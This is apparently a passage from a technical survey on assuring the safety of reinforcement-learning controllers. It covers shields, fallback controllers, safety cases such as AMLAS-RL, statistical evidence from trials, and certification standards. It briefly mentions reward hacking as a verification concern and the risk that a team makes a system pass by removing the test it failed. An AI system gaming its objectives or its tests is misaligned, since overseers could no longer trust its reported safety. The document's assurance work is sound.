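The **intervention rate** is the share of steps on which the protection changes the policy's action. A high rate may mean that the policy is dangerous or that the protection is too cautious. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the effect of interventions on total discounted reward by ηΔ/(1 − γ), where η is the largest probability of an intervention at any step, Δ is the most that one intervention can change the reward for a step, and γ is the discount factor. With η = 0.05, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5. The bound counts only the change in reward at the moment of intervention and omits later effects, such as the time a car may lose for many steps after braking.

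**Switching delay.** The evaluator needs to know the longest delay, because an average can hide a delay that causes a crash. On the pendulum, the network's commands took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just within the 4-millisecond control period. Nesti and colleagues measured 10,000 samples, only about 40 seconds of operation at one sample per period. A command that arrived after the control period would not necessarily be dangerous, because the monitor also checks whether the network's output is up to date.

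**Feasibility of the fallback.** The fallback has to work from the states in which it will take over, so an evaluator should start it at the edge of its supposed safe region, under the strongest disturbances that the operational design domain permits. Nesti and colleagues sampled this edge in simulation while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable state.

In Tomashevskiy's simulated driving experiments, a shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. Its guarantee assumes that some available action always meets the current risk limit, but the fallback picks the action with the lowest predicted risk, which may still be above the limit. Even an action that meets the limit can lead to a collision, because the limit applies to an estimate of the risk from nearby vehicles.

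Combining these measures gives a rough estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose a policy heads for a collision once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1 per cent of such cases, and the fallback fails in 2 per cent of the rest. The collision rate is then 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 3 in 100,000 hours. This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are unrelated to the policy's. If both rely on the same camera and fog obscures its view, the monitor may fail in the same cases as the policy.

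### Wrong models, dead ends and dependence

A shield can allow an unsafe action if its model of the plant is wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the shield a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. The shield then allows only behaviour that meets the safety limit for every probability in those ranges.

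Suppose a car's brake failed in 10 of 100 recorded attempts, and a certain manoeuvre ends in a collision whenever the brake fails. If the permitted probability of a collision is 15 per cent, a shield that uses the estimate of 10 per cent allows the manoeuvre. A robust shield blocks it, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent and so includes values above the limit. With 100 failures in 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to about 8.2 to 12.0 per cent, and the robust shield also allows the manoeuvre.

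Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is no stricter than the ranges require, and show in experiments that shields built on single estimates can violate the safety limit. The guarantee holds with a stated confidence if the data were recorded on the same system that the shield protects, but it does not cover changes since the recordings, such as a worn brake.

A filter that looks only one step ahead may lead the plant into a state where every action is unsafe. Recovery-based shielding avoids this by checking that a way back to safety exists before it allows an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) describes a shield that predicts what would happen if the plant carried out the policy's action once and the fallback controller then took over. The shield computes the range of possible states with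 a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. It allows the action only if the whole range stays safe and ends inside a region that the plant cannot leave under the fallback controller.

By the end of training, the method had no safety violations in any of the ten simulated tasks, over five runs each. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates became reliable. The method assumes that designers already have a linear fallback controller and a region in which that controller is proved safe, and finding these is often the hardest part. For the one-legged robot Hopper, the region was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy was never used. The robot earned exactly 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forwards.

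*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarges the safe region by training an additional fallback policy, and accounts for actuator limits. Goodall and Belardinelli also learn the fallback, by training a second policy to minimise the probability of a violation. Their guarantee holds from the start of training if the plant's transition probabilities are known. Otherwise, the program estimates either these probabilities or each action's risk from experience, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. In every case, the fallback must already be safe enough from all starting states.

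A shield cannot keep a system safe when a sudden outside event leaves no safe action. If another vehicle pulls out and stops 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, braking cannot prevent a collision. A shield that treated this as possible at every moment would hardly let the car move. The designers therefore have to state what they assume about other road users' behaviour, and the shield's safety guarantee holds only while those assumptions are true.

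**Dependence.** A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger, because the filter prevents the consequences. When Yang and colleagues switched the filter off, the success rate of the policy trained with the filter alone fell from 98.8 to 38.7 per cent. Goodall likewise reports that the policy under the shield was still unsafe by itself at the end of training. Penalising the policy for each correction reduces the dependence, as CBF-RL shows. The filter can instead stay on permanently, but then its failure is a hazard, and the machine needs a safe response to it. An evaluator should test the policy with the filter both on and off, even if the filter will always be on in use, to find out how much of the system's safety depends on it.

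## Building the safety case

Trials, proofs, hardware tests and monitors each support a different claim about a controller, and each depends on its own assumptions. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents, according to Sivakumar (2024) in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*.

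### Claims, evidence and context

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a safety argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the notation, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples show how these elements could apply to the delivery vehicle.

| Element | Shape | Example |
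|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The vehicle collides in at most 10 per cent of missions |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each safety requirement separately |
| Solution | Circle | Results of the verification trials |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | One stationary obstacle, eight unsafe zones, 250 units of energy |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The hazard analysis found every relevant requirement |
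| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a collision rate of 10 per cent is acceptable |

A goal is a claim, which the author divides into smaller goals until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. A solution only refers to evidence, so the goal above it must state what the evidence shows. The arrows between elements must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. An assumption applies to the whole branch below it, so if the hazard analysis missed a requirement, the safety argument for the vehicle is in doubt however good the trial results are.

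SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true, and recommends that reviewers argue against the claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, provide templates for "argument defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, "the simulator underestimates stopping distances" would be a defeater for the collision goal, and the developer would have to answer it with evidence or weaken the claim.

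### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a learned component. Each stage produces evidence and supplies an argument pattern, a piece of GSN with blanks to fill in. They designed AMLAS for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Their example is a program that detects stop signs in camera images.

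Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning in July 2025 and called the result AMLAS-RL:

| Stage | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component, system and surroundings, and allocate safety requirements | Unchanged |
| 2. Requirements | Translate the requirements into measures of the model's accuracy and robustness | Often little to translate, because the requirements already describe behaviour |
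| 3. Data | Collect separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, choose one and log the decisions | Also log the reward function and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Test on data unseen in development, with proofs where possible | Carry out the verification plan and look for reward hacking |
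| 6. Deployment | Test the whole system and log erroneous outputs | Log sequences of states |

The second stage is simpler when the policy controls the whole vehicle, because the requirement "the vehicle must not collide" then applies to the policy without conversion. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start with a requirement to locate a sign correctly in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 m of it, but they have to convert this and two other requirements into a threshold on a standard accuracy score, and justify the conversion. A policy that controls only the steering would still need its own requirement, because the brakes also affect whether the car collides.

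The third stage of AMLAS changes most, because a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data as it acts. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Imrie and colleagues apply these requirements to the simulator and the training plan instead of a dataset. Relevance means that simulated sensor readings should resemble real ones, and accuracy means that the simulated physics should match the plant. Balance means that training should explore widely and return to important states often enough. Completeness means that the simulator should cover the operating environment.

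Developers design the reward function in the fourth stage, but it influences which states the policy visits, and so affects the balance and completeness they specified in the third. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap for future work. Until they resolve it, developers should check both properties again after training, for instance by counting how often the vehicle came close to the obstacle.

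An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers may not see it while they work. AMLAS already keeps verification data from developers. The plan needs the same protection because developers who know which starting positions the verifiers will use could add those positions to the training.

### The delivery vehicle's requirements and results

In the first stage, Imrie and colleagues set three safety requirements for the delivery vehicle:

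- **Arrival.** The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60 per cent.
- **Exposure.** It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A HAZOP study found that a cumulative total of about 20 steps could put the goods at substantial risk.
- **Collisions.** It hits the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions, because people may be hurt when they retrieve a damaged vehicle.

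The 60 per cent figure comes from "domain knowledge", and the paper gives no reason for choosing 10 per cent. A full safety case would need to justify both. Test results, however good, cannot show that it is acceptable to send people to a damaged vehicle after one mission in ten.

The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects. The verifiers then ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. They also used 5,000 further trials to build a Markov model of the vehicle's behaviour for probabilistic model checking.

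| | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, near the obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues report that the internal test, the random trials and the Markov model all indicate that the policy meets the requirements, but it missed the arrival and exposure requirements near the obstacle. They therefore advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the three plans, so the policy was never deployed.

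The example shows why verifiers should choose difficult starting positions as well as random ones. The requirement is also ambiguous, since the vehicle might have to succeed in 60 per cent of all missions or in 60 per cent of each type of mission. A developer could use the first reading to dismiss the failure, because random placement sometimes puts the vehicle close to the obstacle and the overall success rate already includes those starts. The context of the claim should specify which reading applies before testing.

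### Testing the vehicle's argument

Even the results that Imrie and colleagues accept do not establish that the vehicle meets its requirements.

**Arrival.** The vehicle succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 57 to 63 per cent, so the true rate could be below 60 per cent. A vehicle with a true rate of 59 per cent would achieve at least 600 successes in about 27 per cent of such tests. The developers would have needed about 630 successes in 1,000 trials, or the observed rate over about 230,000 trials, for the whole interval to lie above 60 per cent.

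The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain. The interval for 57.6 per cent of 250 trials runs from about 51 to 64 per cent, so the vehicle may do no worse there than elsewhere. The safety case still fails, because the developer has to show that the requirement is met and neither set of trials shows this.

**Exposure.** The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the table gives only averages. About three-quarters of missions could break the limit with the average still at 15.94, if each of those missions spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none. The verifiers should count the missions with more than 20 unsafe steps and state how many they can accept, since the requirement as written allows none.

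The collision requirement is the best supported. The 500 random verification trials contained 27 collisions, which gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about 7.4 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For starts near the obstacle, 19 collisions in 250 trials give an upper bound of about 11 per cent, so the requirement is unproved there as well. The internal test result contains an error, because 7.56 per cent of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions.

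The table also omits an important outcome, running out of energy. A trial can end in arrival, a collision or an empty battery, so by elimination about a third of the random trials ended with an empty battery. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the 250 units of energy left, so they took about 89 steps. The vehicles that ran out drove for nearly three times as long, so many were probably stuck or circling. The verifiers could check this by examining those trajectories.

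Model checking adds less evidence than it appears to. The Markov model's probabilities come from simulated trials, so the results have sampling error. Each state records whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, crashed or at its destination, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the zones. The states do not record how long the vehicle has spent in unsafe zones, so model checking cannot verify the limit on this time for a single mission. Adding a counter from 0 to 21 would make this possible, but could multiply the number of states by 22.

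The published formulas also seem to swap two labels. In the state definitions, label 2 means a collision and label 3 means arrival, but the requirements set a probability of at least 0.6 for label 2 and at most 0.1 for label 3. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions and arrive in no more than 10 per cent. The accompanying text shows that Imrie and colleagues meant the opposite, and the reported results fit that intention.

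The formula for exposure adds up unsafe steps until the vehicle reaches state 2, whichever outcome that is. The study's model checker, PRISM, normally returns infinity for such a total if the vehicle might never reach that state. The reported 17.52 steps must therefore come from a different formula, perhaps one that stops at any end state.

The reward function also has a sign error. It subtracts a collision term of −10, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. These are probably printing errors, since the trained vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle, but to confirm that, a reviewer would have to compare the formulas with the program that produced the results.

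Imrie and colleagues state that the simulator can capture the vehicle and its surroundings "perfectly", which is possible only because the vehicle exists solely in simulation. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot, where this claim would become a goal that needs evidence.

### SAFE-RL: questions instead of claims

A team that starts with the claim "the vehicle avoids the obstacle" may look mainly for evidence that it does. Dearstyne and colleagues proposed SAFE-RL in March 2025. It replaces the claims in a conventional safety case with questions to counter this confirmation bias. For the delivery vehicle, the team could ask "In which situations does the vehicle hit the obstacle, and how often?", which it can answer only by looking for collisions.

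The framework organises its questions under three goals. The subgoals include human oversight and post-mortem analysis (investigating failures after they happen). AMLAS-RL provides little guidance on oversight, so the two methods complement each other.

Three users applied SAFE-RL to reinforcement-learning projects on small drones. In some answers, they merely assumed that a safeguard existed. For instance, a developer might answer a question about loss of control with "the operator will take over", without checking whether the operator would notice in time. Gaps can therefore go unnoticed in a safety case built on questions as easily as in one built on claims. One remedy is to leave a question open until its answer cites a test result, log or document. GSN similarly uses a small diamond to mark a goal without support.

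Three users are enough to find such problems, but not to show that questions reduce confirmation bias. Showing this would require giving similar teams the same system, with some teams using claims and others using questions, and comparing how many known faults each group found.

### Earlier safety cases for learned controllers

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a safety argument for controllers that keep learning while in use. Its top goal is that the system is acceptably safe, and four claims support this: the present configuration is safe, the system can change its configuration safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state if it cannot make such a change, and it is safe in that state.

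They give no evidence for any of the four claims because their paper is about the structure of the argument. The structure also needs some rewording, because in GSN the supporting goals must all be true together, and a system cannot be in its normal configuration and its fail-safe state at the same time. Conditional claims, such as "whenever the system is in its fail-safe state, it is safe", would solve this. For a frozen policy, the claim about safe reconfiguration would apply only to updates.

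Bragg and Habli also distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from leading indicators, which warn that a system is approaching danger. A learning controller needs leading indicators to detect when it should stop using its latest configuration. For the delivery vehicle, one such indicator could be a rising share of missions in which it passes within 0.2 m of the obstacle.

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) presents a template for devices in which a learned component passes its output to a conventional control algorithm. The developer first argues that the learned component is safe by itself, and then that the control algorithm is safe if the learned component's output is safe. This division makes the argument easier, but it cannot be used for an end-to-end policy, which has no separate control algorithm.

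Sivakumar built a safety case for a policy that other researchers had trained. The policy controls a QCar, a small model car made by Quanser, at a crossroads without traffic lights. Up to four cars cross at once, and the others may drive cautiously or aggressively, at 0.3 to 1.5 m/s. The policy must avoid collisions in at least 96 per cent of crossings.

The safety case uses only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS. Sivakumar left out the data, learning and verification stages because the system was already trained and tested. That makes it reasonable to omit the data and learning stages, but independent verification requires only the finished policy and would have been the most useful addition.

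The main evidence is four scenarios in which all the cars crossed safely. If each ran once, the results are compatible with a collision rate of up to 53 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the 96 per cent requirement would take 74 crossings without a collision. One of the robustness requirements, that the car "perform as expected" in every situation it may encounter, is too vague to test.

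One hazard is also lost between the hazard analysis and the requirements. The analysis produced two safety goals, preventing collisions and preventing unintended acceleration. Sivakumar reasoned that both serve to avoid collisions with other cars and wrote requirements only for behaviour at the crossing. A car that suddenly accelerated on an empty road would violate none of them. Tracing each hazard to a requirement and then to a test result would reveal this gap.

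### Evidence that people can understand and intervene

A developer may also claim that people can investigate the controller's failures, understand its decisions or take over from it. Trial results do not support these claims, so they need separate evidence.

**Failure logs.** AMLAS-RL requires a log of erroneous behaviour that covers sequences of states, because the last command before a crash may not have caused it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misclassified the situation, began to pull over when it should have stayed still, and dragged a pedestrian. A log of only the final command would show an ordinary manoeuvre, so investigators also need the classification that preceded it.

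For the delivery vehicle, the last 100 steps before a failure contain 4,800 sensor readings and 200 wheel commands, which even a small computer can store. The log should also include the policy version and the remaining energy, which the policy does not observe. A developer can test the log by causing a failure in simulation and asking someone who did not see it to work out what happened.

Logs can also reveal behaviour that no requirement mentions. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It might meet all three requirements and still damage its goods, depending on how it carries them. A log that starts only after a detected failure would miss this, so developers should record some successful missions too.

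A neural network's weights are hard to interpret, but a developer can train a simpler surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the policy. The tree might contain a rule like "if the obstacle is within 0.5 m on the left, turn right". Reading the rules can help an engineer notice a strange one, but the surrogate is evidence about the policy only where the two agree.

A surrogate that closely matches the policy can still mislead an evaluator. If the two choose the same command on 99 per cent of steps, and each step is independent, they will differ at least once in 59 per cent of 89-step missions. The disagreements may also be concentrated near the obstacle, where the policy's behaviour is most complicated, so an evaluator should measure agreement separately in dangerous states. The developer could instead use the decision tree as the controller. Its rules would then describe the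 controller's behaviour exactly, though the tree might perform worse and would need its own trials.

**Human oversight.** A stop button is weak evidence of oversight if nobody can press it in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that operators may lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Stopping may also be dangerous, for example when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

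The safety case needs tests with real operators. An evaluator can introduce faults at unexpected moments, during both ordinary shifts and announced tests, and count how often the operator notices, takes over and prevents harm. Even if all 20 takeovers in 20 trials succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the safety case relies on operators to catch nearly every failure, it needs many more trials or another safeguard.

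### When retraining voids the case

The evidence in a safety case applies to a particular policy, machine and setting. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, under which an argument is valid if valid evidence supports every claim. After retraining, the old trial results are still accurate, but they describe a policy no longer in use.

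Developers do not always have to start again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* distinguishes updates that keep a component's agreed interface, which may need only local checks, from changes to the boundary between components, which can invalidate several claims that depend on it. For the delivery vehicle, the effects could look like this:

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence that may remain valid |
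|---|---|---|
| Retraining in the same simulator | Trial results, Markov model, readable surrogate | Hazard analysis, requirements, simulator validation |
| A different type of range sensor | Trial results, sensor model, tests of any monitor that uses the sensor | Requirements, validation of the wheels and motors |
| A walking person in the area | Hazard analysis, requirements, operational design domain, trial results | Validation of the wheels and motors |

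Even a little retraining belongs in the first row, because it can change a neural network's commands everywhere. In the fuzzing experiments by Kang and colleagues, one fuzzer found fewer failures after the controller was retrained on its crashes, but another fuzzer found more. By contrast, a repair such as ReachECO's replaces commands only in some cells of the state space, so an old simulated trajectory that never entered those cells would be identical under the repaired controller. The developer would need to rerun only the simulations that did enter them.

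After a failed verification, the developers of the delivery vehicle know that the verifiers start it close to the obstacle. If they retrain it with such starts, the same 250 trials become a weaker test, so the verifiers need to devise new difficult situations. The verifiers should also record every change to the requirements and plans, because a team under pressure could make the vehicle pass by removing the test it failed.

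*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a way to organise the repeated work. After a change, the developers reopen the affected goals and rank them by importance for safety and by the effort needed to produce new evidence. They mark whether each goal needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. A program can rerun quick checks automatically, while people examine the goals with the greatest consequences. This works only if someone has recorded which evidence each goal depends on.

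*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that an automated vehicle should never operate with an invalid safety argument after deployment. The developer therefore has to complete the updated safety argument before installing a new policy. New laws, standards and incidents in the field can also require revising the argument, even if nobody has changed the vehicle.

A policy that learns continuously can't meet this condition if its safety case depends on trials of the policy itself, because every update would make the evidence out of date. The case would have to rest on something the updates don't change, such as a monitor and fallback controller. Bragg and Habli consider having the system write and update its own safety case as it learns, but call the idea "highly contentious". If the system misjudged its surroundings, it could repeat the mistake in its safety case.

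## Standards, certification and the law

Before a developer can sell or operate a machine, an authority or an independent assessor often has to accept the evidence in its safety case, under rules written mainly for conventional software. These rules fit a trained network poorly because engineers do not specify its behaviour in advance or program it line by line, as they do with such software.

### What certifiers ask of conventional software

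Aviation has the most explicit demands. Certifiers class each possible failure by its worst effect, and each class has a maximum rate. The class also determines how thoroughly developers must test the program under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. For large aeroplanes, the targets are:

| Worst effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
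| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No coverage target |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1/100 = 10⁻⁹ for each. American guidance for the lightest single-engined aeroplanes allows 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

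Developers must also show traceability. They break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code from them, then link every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

The coverage rule for level A is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is near and the speed is high, or if an operator presses a button. Testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough:

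| Obstacle near | Speed high | Button pressed | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The maximum failure rates apply to whole systems, where engineers can draw on records of how often components break. Engineers have no such records for estimating the probability of a programming mistake, so certifiers accept a rigorous development process for the software instead of a failure rate.

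### Where a trained network falls short

Traceability is the first thing to fail. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that requirements passed down from system to component may not fully describe a learned system's behavior. The delivery vehicle's developers can trace "avoid the obstacle" to the whole network, but not to any particular weight.

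A network can meet the coverage target with very few tests, but the result means little because the target ignores the weights.

Certifiers then have no reason to accept the development process in place of a failure rate. The developer could try to demonstrate the rate through trials, but ruling out more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. The permitted rate for major failures is higher, so demonstrating it takes only about 300,000 hours, which a simulator can supply. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to give the network a task where its failure would have limited consequences, and to rely on a separately assured fallback controller to prevent a catastrophe. The standard ASTM F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft.

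### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Analysts score each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and 1 to 3 for how hard it is for people to prevent that harm. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A.

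If a fault in ordinary traffic could kill someone and the driver could hardly prevent the harm, the hazard scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability. The total of 10 corresponds to ASIL D. If almost any driver could prevent the harm, the controllability score falls to 1, and the total of 8 corresponds to ASIL B. A driverless car has no driver to intervene, so its hazards tend to fall into the stricter levels. For ASIL D, the ISO 26262 target for random hardware faults is below 1 in 100 million per hour. As in aviation, the software has no numerical target.

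A policy can cause a collision even when nothing is broken, for instance by braking too late on wet roads because it trained only on dry ones. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting the system's use, and they search for unknown ones. Falsification is well suited to that search.

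ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to components that use artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among experts than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600 addresses vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what a safety case must consider and calls for independent assessment, but does not set pass/fail criteria for driving performance. It also requires measurements in service to check whether the safety case's claims are still true. For example, if a safety case claims that a car detects cyclists at 50 m, the operator could count how often the car first detects a cyclist at a shorter distance.

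A certificate under one of these standards may provide little information about a particular policy. Forkliftaction's *EasyMile achieves safety certification for driverless tech* (2024) reports that the assessor CertX certified EasyMile, a maker of driverless tow tractors, under ISO 26262 up to ASIL D. The certificate covers the company's process for managing functional safety, and a company with an excellent process could still train a policy that fails in fog.

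### The United Nations rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts, because countries approve vehicles in different ways:

- **UN Regulation No. 185** is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles in its scope.
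- **The Global Technical Regulation** also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law.

Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation has four main requirements. The manufacturer must run a safety management system; test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads; write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task; and monitor and report on its vehicles after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

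These demands concern how the vehicle drives, so they apply equally to a hand-written controller and to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The developer of a learned policy will probably rely more on simulation, and so has to show that the simulator is credible. GlobalAutoRegs describes a draft guidance document on this subject, which also explains which events manufacturers must report but adds no obligations.

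The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, sums up the UN standard for autonomous cars as "at least as safe as a human", but calls the demands on driving skill modest. Showing that a car meets this standard using only data on deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. An authority therefore has to approve the car on other evidence and rely on monitoring to find out whether it is as safe as claimed.

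Regulation 2022/1426 has set the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. AutoTechInsight's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* (2026) describes one step in the approval process. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited how the driving-system supplier Mobileye manages safety and issued a formal recommendation in March. The recommendation applies to the company's safety management, and the vehicle still needs its own approval.

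### Aviation

EASA has been extending its guidance one family of methods at a time, and reinforcement learning came late. The table gives the position in late 2026:

| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 | Not covered |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, final text pending | Not covered, to follow later |
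| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Covered |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Not covered, separate report due in June 2027 |

European aviation has no finished guidance on certifying a reinforcement-learning controller. The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

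The rules proposed in NPA 2025-07 also do not cover full autonomy. EASA's Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems can act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that flies itself using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with no supervising pilot, would fall outside the proposal because of both its training method and its level. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and Level 3 in the draft Concept Paper it released in June.

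The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983. They limited the first edition to supervised learning that ends before deployment. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's page, now gives the end of December. The page also lists a later "gap analysis" report that will compare the standard with the requirements of reinforcement learning.

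The guidance does show what kind of evidence EASA wants. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists measurable bounds on how well the model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain, including edge cases. It argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every input. It cites Reluplex, an early verification program that proved ten properties of neural networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Those proofs cover the advice a network gives for a range of inputs, but showing that two aircraft following that advice will stay apart requires an analysis of the closed loop.

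The draft Concept Paper also offers a partial substitute for traceability, according to an unofficial summary on the blog mefby, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). Instead of tracing each output to a line of code, developers would show that the system is operating inside a precisely described domain for which they have evidence. For Level 3, an independent oversight system, much like a runtime monitor, could replace human monitoring. If a system clearly makes flying safer overall, the developer could receive a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

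That last idea is attractive for a controller that prevents many accidents and causes a few, but the benefit is hard to prove before the system has flown much. Another option in the draft is to run the system alongside the existing controller without letting it act. This would show which commands it would have given, but not what would have happened next.

EASA is starting with applications in which people still fly the aircraft. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerts and traffic detection as the likely first approvals. Approving a traffic detector would set a useful precedent for data and testing, but would leave open how to assess a learned policy that moves the control surfaces.

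### Machinery and robots

The European Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers industrial robots and driverless vehicles that work in ports and yards. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that there is no transition period, so the date a machine reaches the market determines whether it must meet the old rules or the new ones.

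Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most machines comply with the Regulation. But a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, must assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.

This definition covers a reinforcement-learning controller only if the controller ensures a safety function. If a learned policy moves a robot arm while a separate laser scanner stops the arm whenever someone comes near, the scanner performs the safety function and the policy may be exempt from independent assessment. If the policy itself has to avoid the person, it needs independent assessment.

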